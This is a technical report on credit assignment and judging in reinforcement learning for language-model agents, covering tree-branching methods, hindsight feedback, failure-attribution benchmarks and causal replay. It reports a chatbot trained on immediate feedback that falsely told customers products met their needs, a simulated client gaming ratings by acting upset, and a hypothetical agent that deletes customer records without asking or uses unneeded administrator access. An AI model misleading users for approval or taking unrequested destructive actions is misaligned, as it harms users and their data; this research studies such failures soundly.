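*Tree-GRPO*, a method that Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the tree small by splitting it at a few random steps. It trains agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia or the web, where one step consists of the agent's reasoning, a search and the results. The agent first completes $M$ separate runs for a question. The trainer then picks $N$ random steps in each run, and the agent continues from each of them to the end. A continuation from a random step costs about half as much as a complete run, so

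$$\text{number of runs} = M(1+N), \qquad \text{cost} \approx M\left(1+\frac{N}{2}\right)$$

With $M = N = 2$, the trainer gets six runs for the price of four.

Tree-GRPO gives each run two GRPO advantages, one relative to the other runs in its tree and one relative to all runs for the question, and applies their sum to every step of the run. When several runs share a step, their combined effect determines whether training makes that step more or less likely, without calculating separate credit at each branch point. The advantages relative to a tree sum to zero within that tree, so their effects on steps shared by all its runs cancel, apart from effects of run length. Those steps can therefore be judged only by comparison with other trees.

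Ji and colleagues tested the two comparisons separately with Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference on questions requiring several searches.

| Source of credit | Cost of 4 runs, 3 runs per tree | Cost of 8 runs, 7 runs per tree |
|---|---|---|
| Unbranched GRPO | 31.8 | 31.4 |
| Comparison within trees | training collapsed | 34.6 |
| Comparison across all runs | 33.8 | 33.4 |
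| Both | 36.8 | 36.4 |

The average of three runs per tree was evidently too unreliable to train on alone. Comparing across all runs beat unbranched GRPO by two points at both budgets, even though it is the ordinary GRPO calculation. Some of the benefit of branching therefore comes from getting more runs out of the same budget.

Tree-GRPO's lead over unbranched training was largest when the budget was very small. With a budget equal to two runs per question, unbranched training hardly learned to search in several steps and scored 14.9, while Tree-GRPO reached 31.6. With a budget equal to 16 runs, the lead was 3.4 points. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 1.4 and 3.5 points with a budget equal to four runs. Gains were also smaller on questions that usually need only one search, where there are few steps to assign credit to.

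Ji and colleagues show that the comparison within trees resembles DPO applied to single steps. They assume that a run can continue from a branch point in only two ways, one that succeeds with probability $p$ and one that fails with probability $1-p$. Both methods then update the model in the direction

$$w\left[\nabla \log \pi(\text{successful continuation}) - \nabla \log \pi(\text{failed continuation})\right]$$

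where $\nabla$ denotes the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The weight $w$ is $p(1-p)$ for the comparison within trees. For the simplified form of DPO in their derivation, which has no reference model, it is $1-p$ if $\beta = 1$. When success is rare, say $p = 0.05$, these weights are 0.0475 and 0.95. DPO pushes hard toward a success once it is in the data, whereas the tree method's average push is weak because the model seldom finds that success. So the methods share a direction, but they may learn at very different speeds.

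The continuations in this formula also run to the end of the task. Tree-GRPO rewards or discourages the reply at the branch point and everything after it, while REFUEL updates only the two replies at the branch point.

### When the simulated client branches too

Diagnoses and search answers measure task success, whereas *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses trees to improve a model's conduct. The model coaches people on exercise, sleep and similar habits through motivational interviewing, in which the coach draws out the client's own reasons for change and avoids lecturing. A judge, GPT-5.4-mini, rates each of the coach's messages from 1 to 5 on three qualities: encouraging the client's reasons for change, responding well to reasons against it, and empathy.

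Each tree starts with three ordinary exchanges. At the fourth turn, the coach writes three alternative replies, and a model playing the client answers each in three ways. Both branch again at the sixth turn, giving 9 × 9 = 81 endings. Because each reply's value is averaged over three client reactions, it depends less on one lucky or unlucky reaction.

Because every coach message has a rating of its own, the backup adds the ratings up along the way:

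$$Q(n) = r(n) + \gamma \cdot \text{average of } Q \text{ over the next messages}$$

Here $r(n)$ is the rating of message $n$, which is 0 for the client's messages, and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.5. The discount at least halves a rating's weight with every exchange, so a rating at the eighth and last turn counts for at most about 6% when the trainer evaluates the fourth turn.

The trainer keeps a pair of replies for DPO only if one reply's values are at least as high as the other's on all three qualities and higher on at least one. Each tree has one branch point for the coach at turn 4 and nine at turn 6, so up to nine tenths of the pairs can come from turn 6. Long and colleagues write that they select branch points from a range of turns to cover early and late decisions, but in their detailed description every tree branches at turns 4 and 6, so replies in the coach's first three turns are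 never compared.

The client model is also trained, using reversed preferences that favor whatever leads to worse coaching. When each version of the client talked to the same untrained coach, the share of emotional client messages rose from 13.5% at the start to 82.5% in round 8 of 13. The judge's rules give low ratings to a coach who pursues change while a client is upset, so acting upset was an easy way for the client to lower the scores. The values in these trees therefore reflect how well replies work with an unusually difficult client.

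Against the client from round 8, the coach's average rating rose from 2.57 to 4.25. A coach trained on trees with an unchanging client reached 3.10. Over four types of client, 0.33% of the trained coach's sentences contained a fault such as unsolicited advice, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5.5 with the same instructions. The experiment didn't include a coach trained without branching, so we can't tell how much the tree contributed.

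GPT-5.4-mini also rated these final results. A trained practitioner agreed with its preference in 62 of 80 pairs, but the researchers had chosen pairs with large differences in value. Agreement fell from 18 of 20 in round 3 to 13 of 20 in round 9, and the judge was least reliable where both replies were already fairly good.

### Where to split the run

Random branch points will often miss the decision that matters. If only one step in a run of 50 matters, two random picks will include it about 4% of the time. Branching at fixed positions isn't an obvious improvement, since Li and colleagues found in their replays that a reply's position was only weakly related to its effect.

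Some methods branch where the model is least certain what to write next. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) objects that uncertainty doesn't show whether a decision affects success. An agent may be unsure whether to list files or read a manual, which makes no difference, and then be certain about opening the live database, which can affect whether it succeeds.

The search can also favor replies that have worked well so far. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to emotional support chatbots. Its method, AFlow, chooses among support strategies by their average score, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. One model plays the person seeking help, and another rates the chatbot on qualities such as empathy and choice of strategy. Each new result updates the average score of every earlier choice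 on its path.

TreeHCA uses hindsight. For each turn, it asks how much more common that turn is among successful runs than among all runs:

$$\rho(h,m) = \frac{P(m \mid h, \text{success})}{\pi(m \mid h)} = \frac{Q(h,m)}{V(h)}$$

In the database example, the agent opens the live database in 50% of all runs but in only 38.7% of those that end without harm. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 0.77, and the same ratio for making a copy is 1.23. A ratio below 1 means the turn reduced the chance of success, so the trainer should go back to it and try a different action.

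The exact ratio is unknown during training, so Mukherjee and colleagues instead measure how likely the model is to write the correct answer before and after each turn. When this likelihood drops enough, the trainer returns to the point before the turn, and the model writes two new versions of it. The agent carries out both. The trainer then picks one at random, with the higher-scoring version more likely to be picked, and continues it to the end. The original run stays in the tree.

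Favoring promising alternatives distorts the averages. Suppose the trainer selects each option in proportion to its usual probability times $\rho$. Copies then make up 61.3% of the sample instead of 50%, which raises the estimated value of the prefix from the true 0.775 to 0.815. The estimated risk of data loss falls from 22.5% to 18.5%, although the agent is no safer. To correct this, the trainer weights each result by $1/\rho$, so oversampled options count for less. AFlow's running average has no such correction, so its values reflect the search's choices, which can differ from the chatbot's usual ones.

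The correction is exact if the trainer knows how it selected every branch. TreeHCA's actual backup is less precise because it gives inverse weights to all branches under a turn, including the original one, which the model produced without selection by score. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this backup and rely on experiments to show that it works. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches. AT²PO is an earlier tree method that branches and assigns credit according to uncertainty, and GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

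| Where the run splits | Credit rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | TreeHCA | 51.8 |
| Uncertainty | TreeHCA | 51.2 |
| Uncertainty | AT²PO | 50.8 |
| Hindsight | AT²PO | 49.6 |
| Random | TreeHCA | 49.0 |
| Nowhere | GSPO | 47.5 |

Each row comes from one training run. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the full method with three random seeds, its HotpotQA scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its 0.6-point lead over uncertainty-based branching could easily be due to chance. Even its 2.7-point lead over random branching is only suggestive. With AT²PO's credit rule, choosing branch points by uncertainty worked better than choosing them by hindsight, which fits the idea that the choice of branch points and the credit rule should match. The full method took 9 to 11% longer to train than AT²PO.

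A more basic problem with using the substitute for $\rho$ on harmful commitments is that it measures progress toward a correct answer. A cleanup of customer records has no such answer, and opening the live database may well bring the agent closer to finishing. The trainer would need to score danger instead. The safety method COMPASS searches for risky steps.

### How far should a preference push?

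The coaching trees turn their values into hard preferences, which record that one reply is better but not by how much. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AFlow, object in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that training on such labels keeps widening the margin between two replies. DPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin, so training pushes the margin wider with strength $\sigma(-m)$. This strength is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3, but it never reaches zero. In the example with six endings, A succeeded twice and B once. If a trainer reduces this to "A is better" and trains on it for long enough, B's odds relative to A approach zero.

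The objection is weaker when the data preserve disagreement. If A wins two thirds of many comparisons and the trainer keeps every result, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of $m = 0.69$, where $\sigma(m) = 2/3$. Backing up all of a tree's endings into one label discards the win rate.

Their own method, TreeOPSD, gives every turn a finite target. The trainer standardizes the final scores, much as in GRPO, and backs them up to get a credit $V$ for each turn. Let $r$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the turn's tokens, as a geometric mean. The target for this factor is

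$$r^* = \frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{V}{\tau}$$

and the push on the turn is proportional to $q - r/(1+r)$. At first $r = 1$, so the push is proportional to $V$, as in ordinary policy-gradient training. It shrinks as the turn approaches its target and changes direction if the turn overshoots. This can happen because a trainer usually makes several updates from one batch of runs, and updates for other questions change the same model. The constant $\tau$ keeps $r^*$ between 1/3 and 3 in the default setting.

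In the six-ending example, with equal weight for each branch, the targets are 1.16 for A and 0.86 for B. These are small changes for a single token, but they compound over a reply. If each token in a 20-token reply becomes 16% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 20 times as likely. The targets are relative to the model that generated the tree, so each new batch of trees sets new ones. TreeOPSD therefore limits how far one batch can move the model, but it doesn't limit the total change over many batches.

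Zou and colleagues compared finite targets with fixed credits on search agents. TreePO, their control method, used the same trees and the same values of $V$ but no targets. They also ran TreeOPSD without branching, using the same expected amount of compute. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average accuracy, in percent, on questions that require several searches and on longer research tasks.

| Method | Branching | Finite targets | Several searches | Research tasks |
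|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | no | no | 43.4 | 12.2 |
| TreeOPSD, unbranched | no | yes | 43.7 | 11.3 |
| TreePO | yes | no | 43.4 | 13.1 |
| TreeOPSD | yes | yes | 44.1 | 15.5 |

Neither branching nor finite targets helped much alone, but together they raised scores on the research tasks by more than three points over GRPO. With a 30-billion-parameter model, TreeOPSD scored 21.2 on these tasks and TreePO scored 17.6. Two of the four research test sets have only about 100 questions each, so the exact differences are uncertain. None of the methods trained on hard pairwise preferences, so these results don't directly test the objection to such preferences.

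Zou and colleagues also criticize comparing a turn only with its siblings. If every sampled reply at a branch point is good, their relative credits still average zero, so training can't raise all of them together. When the team replaced TreeOPSD's credits with sibling-relative ones, the model did worse on BrowseComp-Plus, one of the research test sets. In theory, though, being unable to raise all the replies together should matter little. A push that all sampled replies share has no effect on average in plain policy-gradient training, because it raises whatever the model happened to write and the probabilities still have to add up to 1.

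A likely reason is that most turns in these trees have no siblings. Each initial run splits at no more than two random points. Everywhere else, a turn has the same backed-up value as the turn before it, so its sibling-relative credit is zero. TreeOPSD's usual credits compare the endings reached from a turn with all runs for the question. This gives turns without siblings a signal too, but that signal again includes the effects of other choices on the same path.

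## Can a judge recognize a bad early decision?

The credit calculations for trees start from scores at the endings, which a judge has to supply. The judge's task differs across the three schemes. Under turn-level feedback, the judge has to predict the consequences of a reply. A judge who compares whole runs or branches can see the consequences, but may blame the wrong step or mistake bad luck for a bad decision.

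### Advice that sounds good at the time

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when judges have to predict the consequences of a chatbot's advice. The chatbot advised simulated customers on purchases, restaurants or university courses. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The chatbot saw all the prices and features, while the customer had to ask about them and then chose one option or none.

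Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option that lacked what the customer needed scored −1. A suitable choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, paying $500 when the cheapest suitable option was $400 scored 0.8.

Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the judge. It compared two conversations either immediately or after being shown how the choice had turned out, for instance whether the new television had the resolution the customer wanted. Two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were trained on 10,000 such comparisons per task.

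In the shopping task, training on immediate feedback made customers more and more satisfied while the real value of their choices fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K screen, but none of the three televisions had one. Training on immediate feedback produced the false claim that two of them did, while training with hindsight produced the correct answer. With hindsight, satisfaction and real value both rose, and real value ended above zero. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same contrast. In an online study with people, training with hindsight also improved participants' results and satisfaction.

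Liang and colleagues explain the difference by whose beliefs enter the rating:

$$\text{foresight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad \text{hindsight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of affairs, such as which televisions have an 8K screen, and $U(s)$ is what the customer can expect to gain if $s$ holds. The customer's belief after the conversation is $b$, and $P$ is the prediction of a separate world model that doesn't read the conversation. The chatbot can raise the first value by making the customer too optimistic, but it can raise the second only by leading the customer to a better choice.

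This removes the incentive to mislead even if the world model is inaccurate, as Liang and colleagues point out. But the world model's mistakes still end up in the labels. If it never predicts data loss, hindsight gives an agent no reason to work on a copy of a database. The experiment also made hindsight unusually easy, because the table already showed whether an item met the customer's needs, which largely determined the measured value.

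The judge who gave immediate feedback had read the entire conversation but had not seen its consequences. Whole-run and branch comparisons can fail in the same way if the run stops too early. An agent's log that ends by reporting a finished cleanup may look fine until someone searches for a customer whose record is missing. To give the judge hindsight, the trainer has to extend the run until the consequences appear, or simulate them.

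Some failures show early signs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored methods that try to tell failing agent runs from successful ones. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, and 1 means every failing run looks more suspicious than every successful one. On programming tasks, the best score for partial runs, averaged over four cutoffs, was 0.82, compared with 0.85 for finished runs. In simulated customer service, the figures were 0.645 and 0.665. Seeing the end of a run thus added little, but these methods predicted only whether the run would fail, not which decision was responsible. On the programming tasks, information about how steps depended on each other gave no measurable benefit once the analysis fully accounted for the size of the run.

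### What people notice in a turn and in a conversation

*RLHS* varied when the judge gave feedback, while *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) varied how much of a conversation each judgment covered. Paid online workers compared chatbots in casual conversations of twelve messages. In the turn-by-turn version, a worker chose between two models' replies at each of the chatbot's six turns, and the conversation continued with the chosen reply. In the whole-conversation version, a worker read two finished conversations and picked the better speaker. Other workers talked with a single model, marked each of its replies, and rated it from 1 to 5 at the end.

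No method was best in every case. Comparing models turn by turn worked well when one model's replies clearly fit the context worse, for example because the two models were trained on different datasets. Comparing whole conversations was usually better at detecting differences that emerged only after several turns, or patterns such as average reply length. Rating one model at a time worked well for similar models that differed slightly in quality, such as a larger and a smaller version of the same system.

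A method that is less sensitive to one of these differences needs more conversations, and more paid hours, to establish it. Turn-by-turn comparison gets more judgments from the same number of replies, but here all six come from one worker in one conversation, so they provide less information than six independent judgments would. Researchers can also reuse finished conversations when they test a new model, whereas turn-by-turn comparison requires new ones.

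These results concern overall chatbot quality, so they support only a limited conclusion about early decisions. Repetition and contradiction exist only across turns, and a judge who looks at one reply at a time can easily miss them. But a judge of whole conversations may not weigh all turns equally. Smith and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people give extra weight to the beginning and end of what they have seen, especially the end if they judge immediately. So a harmful commitment in the middle of a long run may get little attention.

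### Finding the faulty step in a finished run

A judge who knows that a run failed still has to find the step that caused the failure. The benchmark Who&When (2025) tests this on 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. People marked the *decisive error* in each run, which is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have led to success. When the benchmark appeared, the best method named the right step in about 14% of runs, which is close to chance. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested random guessing, which was right in 16% of the benchmark's algorithm-generated runs and 6% of its hand-crafted ones.

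*Who&When Pro* (2026) plants the errors it labels, so people don't have to find them. Its pipeline replays the first part of a successful run exactly, then makes the agent commit an error. Since everything before that point had led to success, the planted error is the label. The pipeline produced 12,326 failed runs involving text, images or video.

Among methods that prompt a language model, the best recent results on both benchmarks come from tracing how errors spread. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what they affected, and picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have prevented the failure. The table compares this method with two simpler ways of using the same model, GLM-5.2, by the percentage of runs in which the chosen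 step was exactly right or at most three steps away.

| Method | Who&When, exact | Who&When, within 3 | Who&When Pro, exact | Who&When Pro, within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 17.9 | 68.5 | 69.7 | 89.3 |
| Check one step after another | 27.2 | 60.9 | 69.0 | 87.7 |
| DeFA | 52.7 | 71.7 | 80.3 | 95.3 |

On Who&When, a 2026 model that simply reads the log is hardly better at identifying the exact step than the best method of 2025. It comes close to the right step about as often as DeFA does, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, plain reading did slightly better than DeFA on this looser measure. But a judge can come close and still confuse a commitment with the harm that follows from it. In the database example, the agent opens the live database at step 2 and deletes records at step 5, so a judge that blamed the deletion would be three steps off and still count as nearly right.

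Tracing how errors spread helps considerably in finding the exact faulty step. When Deng and colleagues removed the connections between errors from the final decision but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Even with these connections, DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of long Who&When runs (33 to 130 steps).

One reason judges miss early errors is that the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In their example, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page, and its attempts to recover also fail. A method that scores each step separately tends to pick one of these later failures as the original error.

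The proposed method traces errors back to earlier steps. It scores each step by how unusual a frozen language model's internal representation of that step is, then adds part of the scores of later steps that drew on it, as measured by the model's attention. With Qwen3.5-9B, this method found the exact step that caused the failure in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated Who&When runs and 34.5% of the hand-crafted ones. The best prompting method with the same model reached 39.7% and 21.8%.

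Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. Deng and colleagues used DeFA to analyze failed runs for a system that writes reusable instructions for spreadsheet tasks. Agents given the resulting instructions solved 6 to 15 percentage points more tasks than agents given instructions based on the system's own analysis.

### Planted errors leave traces

The much higher scores on Who&When Pro may overstate how close fault location is to being solved. Jin and colleagues, who report the highest score, trained a small network on a language model's internal activations. After training on part of Who&When Pro, the network found the error in 91.4% of the remaining text runs. After training on a separate dataset, it found the error in only 45.4% of the algorithm-generated runs in Who&When and 33.3% of the hand-crafted ones.

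Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a likely reason for such gaps. The pipeline plants an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, then resumes the run. For one agent, which plays text-based games, the steps after the error contain no written reasoning, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error in 310 of 311 runs.

The wording also reveals the error. A simple classifier that looked at each step in isolation was right in all 311 runs. For a second agent, whose reasoning usually continues to the end of the run, the classifier was right in 95% of 3,276 runs.

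Xu and Gao then trained language models on the labels for the game-playing agent. These judges scored at least 99.7%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the judges with 1.5 billion parameters lost about 98 points and those with 8 billion lost 31 to 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which was trained on the labels, lost 4 and 9 points. A trainer who used the specialized judges to assign blame would mostly teach an agent where the reasoning stopped.

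This audit didn't test the networks of Jin and colleagues, so we don't know how much of the 91.4% depends on such traces. DeFA is less likely to benefit from them, because it isn't trained on the labels. Xu and Gao found a similar problem in AFTraj, a benchmark in which judges follow a run turn by turn and name the faulty turn when they first raise an alarm. A classifier that read only the current turn found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. Overall, the two tied at 50%, so a judge's score can depend heavily on how many of the errors were planted. The set has only 55 natural failures, and they come mostly from different kinds of tasks than the planted ones, which may explain part of the difference.

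Planted errors can also be easier to recognize than harmful commitments. In one of the game runs, the agent says a book is ready to be placed before it has found one, which contradicts an earlier step. Opening the live database is a harmful commitment, but it doesn't contradict anything in the log.

### When the user rejects a proposal

When a user rejects an assistant's proposal, the rejection can reveal a mistake made earlier in the conversation. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) uses the rejection to work out which earlier message the assistant misread. Its method, LOCI, starts from a list of everything the user might want, such as all available flights, and treats each exchange as a filter on that list. If the user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant keeps only flights before 6 p.m., it filters out the right flight. The assistant may then ask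 several sensible questions before it proposes a flight that the user rejects.

The rejection shows that something went wrong, but not where. For each remaining candidate $x$, LOCI determines which filters must have been wrong if $x$ is what the user wants:

$$b(x) \propto p_0(x)\prod_i L_i(x), \qquad c_i = \sum_{x \text{ removed by filter } i} b(x)$$

$p_0(x)$ is the probability of $x$ before the conversation. If filter $i$ keeps $x$, $L_i(x)$ is $\rho$, the assumed chance that the assistant interprets an exchange correctly. If the filter removes $x$, $L_i(x)$ is $1-\rho$ times a weight for how well this particular error would explain the filter. The score $c_i$ is the resulting probability that filter $i$ was wrong.

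For instance, suppose there are three filters, $\rho$ is 0.9, all prior probabilities are equal, and all error weights are 1. After the rejection, four candidates remain. Filter 1 alone removed two of them, filter 2 alone removed the third, and filters 2 and 3 both removed the fourth. The first three candidates each get a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the fourth gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The probability of being wrong is then 64% for filter 1, 36% for filter 2 and 4% for filter 3. If the highest score is above a threshold, LOCI drops that filter. If it is moderately high, the assistant asks the user to confirm the filter, and if it is low, the assistant carries on.

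Morosini and colleagues tested this in guessing games in which Llama-3.1-8B asked questions about a hidden animal, food, object or place and also played the user. After a wrong guess, the assistant needed an average of 8.1 more interactions to find the answer with LOCI, compared with 20.2 when it checked the most recent filters first and 41.8 when it started over. LOCI also needed 41% fewer interactions than having Llama itself rank the exchanges it might have misread, when both methods confirmed every suspected filter. They suggest that the misreadings also distorted the model's diagnosis, though an 8-billion-parameter model may simply be poor at this task.

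LOCI works because it can compare the rejection with a complete list of possible intentions, which few agent tasks have. The method also assumes that users don't change their minds, and it needs users who object. The passive simulated users in the experiments by Laban and colleagues never objected, so LOCI would have had no rejections to use.

### Bad luck and bad decisions

Hindsight can also mislead a judge, who may condemn a good decision because it ended badly. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated a well-known 1988 experiment with 692 people instead of the original 20. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decided to go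 ahead. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all rated the decision from −3 to 3.

On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, and the patient's decision 1.76 and 0.90. They generally thought that outcomes should count, so part of the difference may reflect how they interpreted the question. But even those who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations lower after a failure.

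Models can make the same mistake. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) showed this with agents that learn from written lessons. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent chose between two tools. A log of at least 180 runs per tool showed that one worked in 80 to 93% of cases and the other in 50 to 70%. In the most important condition, the agent used the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the log and the last result, and chose a tool for the next run.

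Averaged over eleven models, these readers chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect was about four times as large when the log had no statement that failures were independent. In those cases a recent failure could indicate a lasting fault, so switching tools wasn't clearly wrong. Six models showed the effect, while for the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, it was below 10 percentage points. A lucky success with the worse tool had no comparable effect.

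The wording of the request also affected the rate. With the standard instruction after a failure, which was to suggest ways to recover from it, the rate was 11.6%. A reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time lowered it to 7.5%, and a neutral instruction that also allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change lowered it to 3.1%. This matters for fault location, where judges are usually asked which step was wrong, on the assumption that one was. A trainer who asks a judge to explain a failure should also accept the answer that the agent was unlucky.

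Model judges can also be too lenient. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores broken reasoning because the final result is correct. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, judges decided whether the agent or a defect in the task caused failures on programming tasks. Weaker models often blamed the task and invented plausible excuses for the agent. The best judge, which could run code and tests, agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.83 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

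Whether outcome bias harms training depends on how the trainer collects the labels. If judges only report which of two runs ended better, a sound decision will sometimes lose by bad luck, but it will win more often over many runs. This no longer holds if the trainer collects only failed runs, because judges can't see how often each decision succeeds. Suppose our agent now makes a copy in 95% of its runs and opens the live database in the other 5%, with the same risks of data loss as before, 5% and 40%. In 10,000 runs, it will lose data about 475 times after making a copy and 200 times after opening the live database. Copying carries one-eighth the risk, yet it precedes 70% of the losses, so a judge who reads only the failed runs could easily conclude that copies are the problem.

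### Questions a judge can answer

A turn-level judge can reliably answer questions about what is already known, such as whether a claim is true, whether a step can be undone, or whether the agent should first ask for missing information. In the database example, asking which step would be easier to reverse is fairer than asking which will turn out better. The judge also needs facts from a source other than the model's own account, or training may reward whatever sounds convincing. The judge can reasonably predict consequences directly when it can see where a decision leads, as people could in the delivery-van experiment that supported the regret model.

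Judges who compare whole runs can tell which one ended better if the runs include the consequences. For short runs, it is reasonable to also ask them which step was responsible, preferably with a tool like DeFA, but their answers for long runs are wrong too often to use as training labels without further checks.

In a branch comparison, the judge also decides which run ended better, but doesn't have to find the step, because the trainer chose it in advance. If the trainer also wants to know whether the decision was sensible given what the agent knew, the judge should answer that before seeing either ending.

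## What a difference between branches shows, and how many runs it takes

When a trainer goes back and retries a step, that step can seem to have changed the outcome when a later one did, because the agent has to take the later steps again too. Suppose a run of the database agent ended in data loss, and the trainer returns to step 3, where the agent had listed the files. This time the agent reads a manual, which has no effect on the outcome. It then takes steps 4 and 5 again, happens to ask for confirmation at step 5, and the data survive.

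*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses this problem with a tool that intervenes in recorded runs. At any step, the tool can resample the agent's action from the same model, force a particular action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the history the agent sees, or hand the rest of the run to another model. Everything before that step stays the same. The agent then finishes the run many times, and the tool reports how often the run ends badly, with a confidence interval. Resampling the action is the basic test because it changes only the random draw.

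### Redrawing the steps of a harmful run

In one example run, the agent opened the live database at step 2 and at step 5 deleted customer records without asking. We assume that steps 1, 3 and 4 don't affect the risk of losing data.

| Redraw from | Chance of harm | Drop from the original run | Harm added by the original step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.225 | 0.775 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0.225 | 0.775 | 0.175 |
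| Step 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Step 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Step 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Any later step | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Redrawing step 2 lowers the chance of harm from 1 to 0.225, the agent's usual rate, because the agent may now make a copy. Redrawing step 1 lowers it by the same amount. Redrawing step 3, 4, or 5 lowers it to 0.40, and redrawing any step after the deletion doesn't change it. The size of the drop therefore can't identify the responsible step.

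Shah's solution is the *point-of-commitment rule*, which picks the latest step that still has a statistically clear effect when redrawn. In Shah's example, a message tricks a customer-service agent into giving a refund, and the rule picks the decision to refund, not the later command that issues it. In the database run, the rule picks step 5, where the outcome became certain. The harmful commitment, despite its similar name, is a different step. The agent made it at step 2.

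The last column of the table shows how much the chance of harm rises from one row to the next. For step 2, this rise is the advantage from the start of this report with its sign reversed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) also measures the value of each prefix by running the agent onward from it, and uses these values to examine what human and model labels of the "first mistake" measure.

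A branch comparison avoids the confusion if both continuations are new. Listing the files and reading the manual at step 3 both lead to harm in 40% of continuations, so the expected difference is zero. The problem returns if the trainer picks a harmful run as one of the two branches. A new continuation from step 3 then has a 60% chance of avoiding harm and beating the original, whichever of the two actions the agent takes.

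### When harm takes two bad steps

The data loss required both the live database and the deletion, so there is more than one reasonable way to divide the blame. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, do this by averaging over every order in which we could fix the steps of the original run. Let $v(S)$ be the chance of harm when the agent repeats its original actions at the steps in $S$ and redraws all others. For two steps, the Shapley value of step 2 is

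$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{2,5\}) - v(\{5\})\right]$$

In our example, $v(\emptyset) = 0.225$, $v(\{2\}) = 0.40$ and $v(\{2,5\}) = 1$. If deleting the same records from a copy causes harm in 10% of cases, then $v(\{5\}) = 0.55$. Step 2 gets 0.31 and step 5 gets 0.46, which again add up to 0.775 before rounding. The earlier table gave step 2 only 0.175 because it counted just the risk the step added before anyone knew about the deletion.

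Shah tested the method on small artificial processes with known causes. In one three-step process, harm occurs only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each does so in 30% of redraws. The correct values are 0.455 for each of these two steps and 0 for the third, and the method estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Redrawing one step at a time would give the two steps effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, although the total effect is only 0.91. In another test, the point-of-commitment rule correctly identified the middle step of a three-step process as the decisive one.

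These tests show that the calculations work, but not that the method finds causes in real agent runs, which are much longer. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the tool can only sample them. Some combinations are also unrealistic; for example, an agent working on a copy might never issue the deletion command that we force it to repeat.

### Three steps a trainer could blame

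Suppose the agent also logged in as an administrator at step 1, although an ordinary account would have been enough. This was careless but didn't change the outcome, because the ordinary account can delete records too. Three common definitions of the decisive step now give three different answers.

| Target | Step in this run | Lesson if training discourages it |
|---|---|---|
| First risky step | 1, logging in as administrator | Use only the access the task requires |
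| Earliest step whose correction saves the run | 2, opening the live database | Work on a copy |
| Last step at which the run can still be saved | 5, deleting without asking | Ask before deleting |

An agent that learns only to use an ordinary account can still destroy customer data with it. One that learns only to make copies will still delete without asking when a task requires the live database. One that learns only to ask before deleting will keep opening live databases.

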